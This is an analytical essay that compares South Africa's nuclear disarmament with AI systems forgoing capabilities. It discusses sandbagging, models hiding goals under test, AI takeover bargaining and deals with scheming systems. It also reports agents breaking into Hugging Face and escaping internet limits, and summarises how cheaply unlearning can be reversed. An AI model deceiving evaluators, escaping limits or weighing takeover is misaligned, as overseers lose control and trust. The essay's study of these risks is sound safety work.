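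In 1993 critics still doubted South Africa's account of its nuclear programme. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American expert, that six bombs would have used 150 kilograms of enriched uranium and that another 250 kilograms was unaccounted for. But the enrichment plant had also supplied a research reactor that foreign suppliers refused to fuel, so one would expect it to have made more than the bombs needed. The same article quoted Renfrew Christie, a Cape Town academic jailed for passing nuclear secrets to the ANC, as saying that South Africa had also developed nuclear artillery shells. No evidence of finished shells has emerged in the three decades since.

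The government's record did not help it, because it had denied for years that it had nuclear weapons. De Klerk insisted to reporters that "it wasn't a lie" because the aim had been to keep others uncertain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. The American State Department nevertheless welcomed his statement at once. His government was dismantling apartheid, letting inspectors go wherever they asked and seeking good relations with the West. An unfriendly government with the same gaps in its records would have had a much harder time convincing others.

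### The uranium that South Africa kept

South Africa melted down the weapons but kept the uranium at the Pelindaba nuclear research centre near Pretoria, under IAEA inspection. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* (2015) found that the uranium was stored in a former silver vault and was enough for about half a dozen bombs. *Uranium stockpile will stay in country*, from the South African news site IOL, put the amount at 220 kilograms. Sagan's figure for 2002 is at least twice as large, probably because it includes enriched uranium that was never in a weapon.

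The United States tried for almost two decades to get rid of this stock, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Fate of South Africa's Nuclear Material* (2015). In November 2007 raiders broke into Pelindaba. South African officials played the raid down, but American officials and a confidential South African security report concluded that the raiders were after the uranium. President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 and 2013. According to a CSIS commentary, he asked Zuma to dilute the uranium or exchange it for low-enriched uranium worth $5 million. Zuma refused, as his predecessors had. His foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, said that South Africa was "not about to be handing over any of our material to anybody for safekeeping".

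None of the American officials whom the Center for Public Integrity interviewed thought that South Africa wanted to rebuild its weapons; they worried about theft. South Africa had therefore convinced even a suspicious great power that it would stay unarmed, although it kept the hardest part of a bomb to make in a vault. Japan's plutonium is a similar case, except that Japan has an alliance with the United States and South Africa does not. South Africa's assurance came from dismantling its weapons, the openness that followed, and the lack of any enemy a bomb would be useful against.

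South Africa still has the option, however. IOL's *Terrorists could steal SA nuclear fuel* says the uranium gives the country "a theoretical ability to regain" its status as a nuclear-armed state. South Africa's reasons for keeping the uranium seem to have little to do with weapons. De Klerk wanted it for making medical isotopes, and later governments resented being asked to surrender it by a country that kept thousands of warheads. But, as with Japan's plutonium, a future government would inherit the material whatever those reasons were.

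### Whether the knowledge can be lost

South Africa could have given up the uranium by signing an agreement, but many people think that no state can unlearn how to build nuclear weapons. A group of prominent American scholars compared the discovery of how to build them to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished".

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disagree. Their study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge. People cannot fully put tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, into words, so they pass it on by working together. If nobody practises a skill and its last practitioners die, others have to rediscover it, which may be no easier than discovering it the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons design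 depends on such skills, so after a pause of about two generations a state would have to reinvent the bomb even if it still had the documents.

Part of their evidence comes from the first bomb project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought making a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and a few younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because so many unforeseen practical problems had come up.

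MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer with the right scientific training needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and given up. The designers had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that they could not keep their skills without testing. But the minority who favoured a ban agreed that the skills could not all be written down.

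Other countries' programmes provide more independent evidence. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build it. Britain took five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. An American official said that having the cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". However, the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build plants to make fissile material, so their totals cannot show how long the weapon itself took.

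An experiment that the Livermore weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s supports the opposite view. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they eventually produced a design it thought credible. This is strong evidence that secrecy alone will not protect the basic idea. It is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the three physicists never had to build anything, and most of the lost skills would be those of making a design work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs besides the will to have a bomb, including specialists in materials and electronics and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Published papers cannot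 supply these.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that anyone who starts again will know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not. They also concede that civilian nuclear power and conventional arms industries teach some of the same skills, and that a state willing to accept a crude weapon might need far less skill than one that wants a modern arsenal. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that the South African programme partly took such short cuts. The one country that has dismantled its arsenal is therefore one where their argument is weakest, because it had less skill to lose.

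The American laboratories show how hard it is to preserve weapons skills without testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and by 2005 the head of its nuclear weapons agency said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. The government responded with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and with underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* credits these with helping the laboratories to train a new generation, though confidence in the weapons still rests on expert judgement. If such skills survive only with heavy government spending, they should fade in a country that spends nothing on them.

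South Africa has funded no nuclear weapons work since 1990, and an engineer who was 35 then is now 71. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's measure, the skills would disappear between about 2040 and 2050, so a government that wanted a bomb today could probably still find a few people to advise it.

The loss of skill, though permanent, also reassures neighbours less than one might expect. Inspectors cannot measure what retired engineers remember the way they can weigh uranium, and outsiders may not notice the decline for years, as in Sweden. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect the benefit to come later, when restarting would take a state so long that others would probably detect the attempt.

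### How long each step takes to reverse

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the whole network is dismantled. Asking how hard disarmament is to reverse is more useful than asking whether it can be reversed, since every part of it can be, given enough time. The table orders the steps by how long they take to reverse.

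| What the state has done | What it would take to reverse | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Declared that it will not have nuclear weapons | A cabinet decision | Days |
| Banned them in national law | A vote in parliament | Weeks or months |
| Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Notice under Article X | Three months |
| Dismantled its weapons but kept the fissile material | Rebuilding the weapons | Months to a few years |
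| Diluted or exported the material but kept the plants | Producing new material, then weapons | From several months to a few years |
| Closed and taken apart the plants as well | Building new plants first | Four to ten years or more |
| Lost the skilled people too | Training a new team as well | A decade or more |

The times in the lower half are estimates. The figure for new plants combines the Swedish planners' estimate for a reprocessing plant with Fuhrmann's average for producing significant amounts of fissile material. No state has rebuilt a dismantled arsenal, so the figure for that step is a judgement. A state that had tested its weapons would presumably rebuild faster than one that had not. The first three steps, the declaration, the law and the treaty, do not slow down a government prepared to cheat, because it can start work in secret while they are still in force.

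A state's place in this order depends on its quickest remaining route to a weapon. South Africa kept the uranium from its old bombs, so for about half a dozen new ones it belongs with the states that have dismantled their weapons and kept the material. Without that uranium it would seem to belong near the bottom of the table, because it closed the enrichment plant that had supplied the bombs, and many of its weapons engineers have retired or died. For a larger arsenal it would have to build new plants, which would take years.

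Accepting the American offer of 2011 would have removed South Africa's short route to a weapon. Once it had diluted the uranium or sent it abroad, even a small arsenal would have required a new enrichment plant. The time needed would have grown from perhaps a year or two to nearer ten years, a larger increase than any other single step open to South Africa would have brought.

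## What an AI system shows by forgoing a capability it could acquire

Inspectors could have weighed any uranium that South Africa gave up, but they cannot weigh an ability, and an AI system may be able to regain one much faster than a state can rebuild an arsenal. If a system could write software that breaks into a power grid's computers, or could learn to within days, but does neither, its developer and foreign governments might take this as a sign that the system is safe. Whether they should depends on exactly what it has forgone, who made the choice and what was lost by making it.

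### Not using, not acquiring and removing

An AI system that has a capability but does not use it is like a state that keeps finished weapons in storage. A system that could acquire a capability but does not is closer to Japan, which has the means to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. Removing a capability from a system resembles South Africa's dismantlement of its weapons.

| Kind of forgoing | Who decides | What a reversal takes | Who could see a reversal |
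|---|---|---|---|
| Not using | The system, by declining a task; its developer, through training and filters; a government, through law | One answer or action | Whoever monitors the system's work, usually the developer |
| Not acquiring | Mainly the developer, by leaving out the training; a government, by limiting it; the system, if it can gather its own data and tools | More training, or new tools | The developer; outsiders only if the training needs a great deal of computing |
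| Removal | The developer, or a government that orders it | Retraining, or running an older copy | The developer, if the work happens on its own machines; otherwise perhaps nobody |

An AI system's refusal protects others only while the system keeps refusing, and other people may be able to make it stop. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

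Forgoing a capability may take deliberate effort. Patell and Guest expect AI systems to gain dangerous abilities as a by-product of becoming more capable in general, so a developer would have to suppress those abilities as they emerged. A government could require chips that enforce such a limit, but that technology may take several years to develop. Even with such chips, a system that couldn't design weapons might still do general research that other people could turn into weapons.

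It is hard to confirm that a capability has been removed, because a system that fails a test may be deliberately underperforming to hide the ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Who chose the restraint also affects what it shows. If a system declines a task that nobody trained it to decline, its refusal is some evidence of its own dispositions. If its developer trained it to refuse, the refusal mostly reflects what the developer wanted and how well the training worked. Removing the capability is no evidence of the system's dispositions, because the system had no say, but it does more than any other kind of forgoing to take the means away.

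### Why cheap restraint is weak evidence

An ill-disposed system would harm people to get what it wants, given a good enough opportunity, and a well-disposed one would not. The sceptical argument is that both will hold back when they give up little by doing so. The well-disposed system has no wish to do harm. The ill-disposed one, if patient, expects that an early attempt would fail and that its developer would then retrain it or switch it off, so it waits until it is stronger.

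There is some evidence that AI systems can behave like this. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which models hid their goals during safety evaluations and appeared to share their developers' aims only while under test. The experimenters designed the situations to bring out conflicts between the models' goals and their developers' aims, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

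Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular system is ill-disposed. Forgoing the capability is cheap, so 95 per cent of ill-disposed systems forgo it, and so do all the well-disposed ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are ill-disposed and 285 of them hold back, along with the 700 others. The chance that a system that has held back is ill-disposed is therefore

0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985 = 0.289.

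The observer has learned almost nothing about the systems that held back, though the 15 that did not have given themselves away.

Now suppose that an ill-disposed system would give up a lot by forgoing the capability, and only 40 per cent of such systems do so, while all well-disposed systems still do. The chance that a system forgoing it is ill-disposed becomes 0.12 / 0.82, or 0.146, about half the observer's starting estimate. The drop comes entirely from the 60 per cent of ill-disposed systems that are unwilling to forgo it.

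Ten refusals to acquire a capability may be hardly better evidence than one, because a system that is waiting for an opportunity will refuse every time until the opportunity comes. If the refusals were instead independent tests, each of which 95 per cent of ill-disposed systems passed, the chance that the system is ill-disposed would fall to about 0.20. Restraint is more informative when the system has passed up an opportunity despite having good reason to think it would succeed. Developers can stage such opportunities, but a capable system may recognise the test.

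### Costly signals and closed-off options

The calculation that gave 0.146 assumed a cost that deters ill-disposed systems but not others, and such costs are hard to find. Patell and Guest write about a government, but an AI system trying to show that it is safe faces the same difficulty. They distinguish costly signals, which work by imposing a cost, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the harmful act very difficult or impossible.

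A simple game can illustrate the signaling problem. A state is about to gain overwhelming power, and its rival cannot tell whether it is restrained or aggressive. If the rival attacks now, each side loses c. If the rival waits, an aggressive state will use its power and gain V, while a restrained state would gain nothing by using it. Suppose the state can prevent the attack by spending money up front that it cannot recover. A restrained state would spend up to c, the loss it avoids. An aggressive state would spend up to c + V, because it would also gain V by dominating its rival.

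If c is 1 and V is 5, any price above 1 drives away the restrained state, while the aggressive one would pay up to 6. Patell and Guest conclude that spending money this way cannot show restraint. It might even suggest the opposite. If a high price led 90 per cent of ill-disposed systems but only 60 per cent of well-disposed ones to hold back, the chance that a system holding back was ill-disposed would rise from 0.30 to 0.39.

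If a state is penalized only when it breaks its promise, and the penalty is larger than V, even an aggressive state will prefer to keep its word. Restrained and aggressive states then behave alike, so the rival learns nothing about which kind it faces, but it is safe either way. With a similar penalty, people could be assured about what an AI system will do without knowing anything about its character.

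It is hard to make the penalty large enough and to enforce it, because a state that dominated all the others would have little to fear from their anger. Patell and Guest consider having the state hand over something valuable beforehand. For example, the United States might house many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest concede that a strong enough state might seize the chips back, and that sums that look enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

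A developer might guarantee that its systems lack a dangerous capability, or that they have it but would refuse to use it even if their operators demanded it. If rivals were certain that such a foreclosure guarantee held, they would not need to judge the government's intentions or ask how much it had given up.

However, they would have to be certain that the systems they know about have the limits claimed, and that there are no others. Confirming the second point might mean tracking large amounts of computing across a whole country to rule out secret data centres.

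A guarantee would also have to cover later systems, because AI systems already help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. They doubt that anyone could make this work reliably across generations, and they think it could be dangerous if it did work. Developers want to be able to correct a system's goals after a mistake, and a rule that nobody can remove would prevent that. The same technique could also lock in a bad rule.

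### What cheap restraint still provides

The sceptical argument concerns a system's disposition, but other people also care about what the system could do. Suppose an ill-disposed system would have an even chance of causing great harm with the capability and a one-in-twenty chance without it. If a system gives up little by declining to use the capability but keeps it, the danger is 0.289 × 0.5, or about 0.14. If it makes a large sacrifice that halves the suspicion but leaves the capability in place, the danger is about 0.07. If the developer removes the capability, the danger is 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.015, although nobody has learned anything about the system's character.

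The best argument for taking an AI system's restraint seriously, even when it is a poor signal, is that a weaker system has less to use against people if it turns on them. This argument holds only if the system really lacks the capability and does not acquire it later.

Restraint also gives people time, which may matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because people are still learning how to examine AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, predicts that developers will later have much better tools for investigating a system's motives. If a developer kept the records and a copy of the system, it could then find out whether the system had ever sabotaged its work. But a patient system may also grow stronger while it waits. The delay favours people only if their ability to check the system improves faster than the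 system's ability to hide or act.

A clear rule makes a later reversal easier to see, which was the idea behind the 1946 plan for atomic energy. If a developer bars an AI system from all work on breaking into computers, a single instance is enough to warn its staff, whereas if it allows such work for security testing, they have to judge every case. The strict rule also prevents legitimate uses, and it helps only if someone is watching and can act before the harm is done.

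Salib and Goldstein oppose a general right to privacy for AI systems partly because a system could use it to develop new capabilities in secret. They add that if people could not judge how strong AI systems were, compromise would be harder to reach, which would make violent conflict more likely.

Partial assurance may also be enough. Patell and Guest point out that America's rivals may doubt that AI can give any country overwhelming power, that the United States would be the one to get it, or that the United States would use that power to destroy them. Given these doubts, modest reassurance might keep them from attacking. The same applies to a developer deciding whether to keep using a system it does not fully trust.

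### Why a promise loses value as the system gains power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher who has also written with Salib, applies Fearon's bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what two sides are fighting over. An AI system with a 30 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 of the original total, from a war, so it has good reason to keep a settlement that gives it 0.3. If its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 0.72 from a war, and the same settlement is a bad deal. Keeping the settlement stops being in the system's interest once its chance of winning passes 37.5 per cent, even if its goals have not changed.

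Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power in this way. More data and computing have improved them predictably, some of their abilities have appeared suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. Sudden jumps worry him most because a gradual shift leaves time to adjust the bargain, as in the model of commitment between states. He would limit the growth of AI capabilities and rule out self-improvement.

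He also describes a difficulty with that remedy. An agreement about whether a system may improve itself, or whether people may switch it off, determines who will be stronger afterwards. Even a compromise that allows some self-improvement shifts power to some degree. The system has the same problem, because giving up a capability makes it less able to hold people to what they promised in return.

Goldstein's model covers only a middle range of AI strength. He thinks that bargaining theory does not apply to systems dramatically stronger than people, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens.

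Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, estimates how much people would have to offer a system to stop it from trying to seize power. Suppose they sincerely offer half of all future resources. If there is only an even chance that they would keep their promise, and the system halves the value again because it cannot be sure that the evidence it sees is genuine, the offer is worth an eighth of future resources to it. A system that values resources in proportion to their amount would prefer that offer to an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. By the same arithmetic, a system with more than a 25 per cent chance of success would refuse even an offer of everything.

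The figures are rough guesses, and Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much. A system with modest wants would need less, and some might be content with a millionth of the universe's resources. But he thinks people would probably give a helpful system that much anyway, so promising it would change little.

### Deals with systems that may be ill-disposed

Redwood Research concentrates on systems that are still weak. It proposes deals with "early schemers", systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such a system has poor alternatives to a deal, because more capable systems will probably replace it and may not share its goals.

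The developer would offer to donate to a foundation that represents the system's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people could judge whether the system had kept its side of the agreement. In return, the system would reveal how its goals conflicted with its developers' goals, stop sabotaging safety research, and not try to take over.

Some of these services are much easier to check than others. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests that a system could prove its misalignment by supplying innocent-looking prompts that reliably make other copies of it misbehave. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* concludes that people could probably verify only afterwards that a system had refrained from a takeover, so the less they trust the system, the less they should value its restraint.

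A promise not to take over is therefore another form of restraint that gives up little, and a patient system would readily make it. A confession is much better evidence, because an ill-disposed system that confesses gives up the concealment it needs in order to wait. A well-disposed system might also confess, perhaps because its training data led it to treat confession as the expected answer. Redwood would probably pay only systems that were actually scheming and able to help. A confirmed confession shows that a system is ill-disposed, but a system that turns the offer down may have nothing to confess or may be holding out for a better one.

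Salib and Goldstein argue against relying on one large promise. They think that under present law, people and AI systems with human-level abilities would each do best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. An agreement not to destroy each other would not be credible, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, so that the two sides could make many small trades. People might, for example, supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side would then have a reason not to attack, because attacking would end a profitable trade.

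This arrangement lasts only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could keep trading even with systems that outdid them at everything, provided the systems were limited by a shortage of chips. People do not need AI chips to live, so a system could pay them to look after its computers and save its chips for work it valued more. If the shortage were of energy, which people do need, the system would do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

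Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to improve themselves, even if the systems could trade with people. People who expected a system to become dramatically stronger would have reason to take back the other rights they had granted it, and the system would know this. In Salib and Goldstein's view, forgoing self-improvement helps make the rest of the bargain believable to both sides.

AI systems have reasons to distrust people. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. A company may also offer things that only governments or later generations could deliver, such as a share of resources in the distant future. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Iran could respond by enriching more uranium,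 but an AI system that had revealed its secrets could not take them back.

Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that a system promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and be compensated later if checks show that it complied. A short term gives the balance of power less time to shift. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if AI progress is very fast, there may be hardly any period when a system is strong enough to be worth paying and too weak to turn the offer down.

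### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Unlike a state, an AI system can be copied by anyone who has its weights. Removing a capability from one copy leaves it in all the others, so an assurance has to cover older versions and stolen copies too. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right for AI systems to reproduce because large numbers of copies that could easily coordinate might have less reason to keep the peace. But copying also makes a system easier to check. A developer can put identical copies through the same decision a thousand times under different conditions, which nobody could do with the Swedish cabinet of 1965. This works as long as the copies do not realise that they are being tested.

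The two cases also differ in speed, because a state that must first build a reprocessing plant gives other governments years to object, while an AI system that has merely been declining to use a capability can use it in its next action. The system's breakout time is then close to zero, so others cannot respond unless they have arranged in advance to block the action automatically. Goldstein worries that AI systems would also force people to make hurried decisions, which contain more mistakes.

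Inspectors in South Africa could check a balance of uranium, but AI skills have no equivalent of fissile material to account for. The closest things are chips and electricity, because training a large model takes a lot of both and outsiders can detect some of that use. But the same chips have many ordinary uses, and restoring one capability to an existing model may take far less computing than training a new one.

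Argentina and Brazil could reassure each other by accepting the same inspections. Goldstein argues that such reciprocity requires the two sides to be similar enough to offer matching restraint. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so people could not easily match the restraint they were asking AI systems to show. He suggests deliberately making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AI systems their own physical territory.

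A developer can record what an AI system does on its computers, examine the system's internal workings and retrain it. States have no comparable access to one another, since inspectors cannot examine the minds of a government's leaders. This access makes assurance easier in some ways, but researchers still have little insight into how a trained system reaches its decisions, so complete access to the weights is not enough to know the system's goals.

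Retraining also makes restraint less informative. A government that holds back has usually made that decision itself, even if under pressure. A developer can train an AI system to hold back or to stop holding back, and a government can order the developer to do either. Patell and Guest note that a country's intentions can change with its leaders, and that the prospect of great power may change the leaders themselves. An AI system's dispositions can change with every new version. An outsider therefore has to judge the developer and its government as well as the system.

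By default, an AI system forgets a negotiation when the conversation ends, so Redwood Research proposes training it on documents about the deal. It might also act on different goals when given different instructions, so a promise it made in one setting might not hold in another. Even if a foreign government became convinced that a model would refuse to help in an attack, it would have to keep checking, because the developer could alter the model after any inspection.

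## How quickly a forgone AI capability can be regained

If a developer can alter a model after any inspection, the value of removing a capability depends on how long the removal takes to undo. Researchers have measured this for language models. They train a model that lacks knowledge of a subject on text about it and record how much training restores the ability. The results are the closest thing in AI to an estimate of breakout time, although they apply only to someone who has the model's weights.

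### Unlearning after training

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict text across a huge number of documents. They can then fine-tune it with a much shorter round of training for a particular purpose. Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to make the model worse at one subject without affecting its other abilities.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training (a step is one update of the weights) had consistently undone existing unlearning methods. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning often suppresses abilities without removing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, calls this a "wrapper".

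Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain an ability that barely shows in its behaviour. They trained one small model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another of the same size on the English text alone. Next, they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned the language. The same happened with multiplication and division.

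An inspector who had only questioned the two models before the last stage would have judged them equally unable to use Korean, although one had a much shorter breakout time. Outsiders usually test AI systems by questioning them, so when they find that a capability is missing, they still know little about how quickly the system could gain it.

A model may also regain removed knowledge without anyone intending it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines cases in which further training on harmless text, some of it seemingly unrelated, brought back what a model was meant to have forgotten. In one case, training on text about a novel's characters brought back passages from the book. A company that adapted such a model for an ordinary customer could reverse the removal by accident, a risk that has no real parallel among states.

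Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut one open model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4 per cent. But the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent. According to the paper, the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place.

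### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and his colleagues tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology at all. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered out documents on the subject. The filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, used late in training, had a second program check the flagged documents. Filtering increased the computing needed for training by less than 1 per cent.

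The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor guide, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer.

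The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, or about 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words). That is more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods could withstand. Training on unrelated text quickly undid the fine-tuned safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. The further training took about 17 hours on two chips and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which the models had trained. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more. They think that good text on the subject may be harder to get than computing power, since the research material they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, text is the scarce ingredient in regaining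 a missing AI capability, roughly as fissile material is in building a bomb, and controlling it would lengthen the breakout time more than any change to the model.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, so a model with a search tool may not need to have learned the subject. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. A developer might therefore use it to keep knowledge of virology out of a system, but probably not to make the system well behaved.

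Two studies from 2026 disagree about what happens as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens from the training data worked better than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It also needed 13 times as much further training to recover the medical capability as a model put through unlearning.

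When Rathi and Radford filtered out whole documents, the model needed only 1.5 times as much further training as the unlearned one to recover, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage for filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams used different unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less further training to return to normal performance, relative to the computing used to train them.

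Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the reverse in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. Larger models had a wider gap in performance on viral proteins and needed a larger share of the original training to close it. But at every size, training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the original 315 billion. For the largest model, this cost under $80 in computing.

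The protein sequences were public and free to collect, and the tests measured predictions about proteins, not whether anyone could use those predictions to do harm. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Their estimate assumes that the capability is recovered at 10,000 training steps, but *Deep Ignorance* reported only that its models resisted recovery for that long, so the real cost could be higher.

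These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much stricter filtering. It also mentions a case in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and raises doubts about how well filtering can separate overlapping skills, such as attacking computers and defending them. A developer that wanted a system to be good at security but unable to break into a power grid might find no set of documents whose removal would achieve both.

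### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering requires a developer to sort all its training text in advance. Lee and colleagues made unlearning last longer without this step. They applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a new one from random weights to imitate it, a process called distillation. The new model learned only what the old one displayed, so it did not acquire the ability still hidden in the old one.

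In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, distilled models relearned the removed subject far more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered text. Training a new model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model's weights and then repairing them by imitation. The more they damaged the weights, the longer the removal lasted and the more computing the repair took. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered text did, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing.

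The advantage was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google. The method made the removal more durable, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly 5 per cent, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training set contained.

In both approaches, durably removing a capability takes nearly as much compute as training the model again. A removal that takes little compute can also be reversed with little compute. Even after a durable removal, a developer that has kept the original weights can regain the capability in the time it takes to load them.

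### Pauses that a company can end

Companies have also restrained themselves by pausing work or holding back a model, and these steps are even easier to reverse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was company policy and, like Japan's non-nuclear principles, was not legally binding.

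In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and then restarted it. In September the company stopped more of its work after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

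Late that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

These decisions had some value for others, since OpenAI gave up the income from a finished product and each pause gave its staff time to improve their controls. But they did nothing to slow a restart, and OpenAI itself would judge when its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders had to rely largely on the company to know whether a pause was still in force. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI took a step towards changing this by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator might notice a restart early, but that helps only if someone then has the power to object.

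Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge also applies to governments. A developer or country that pauses alone may lose its lead, so it will want to know how long the lead would last and whether it can rely on a rival's promise to pause.

### How long two countries could keep a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to answer both questions by modelling a pause between two rival countries. Gan starts from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all large training runs would take place in audited centres.

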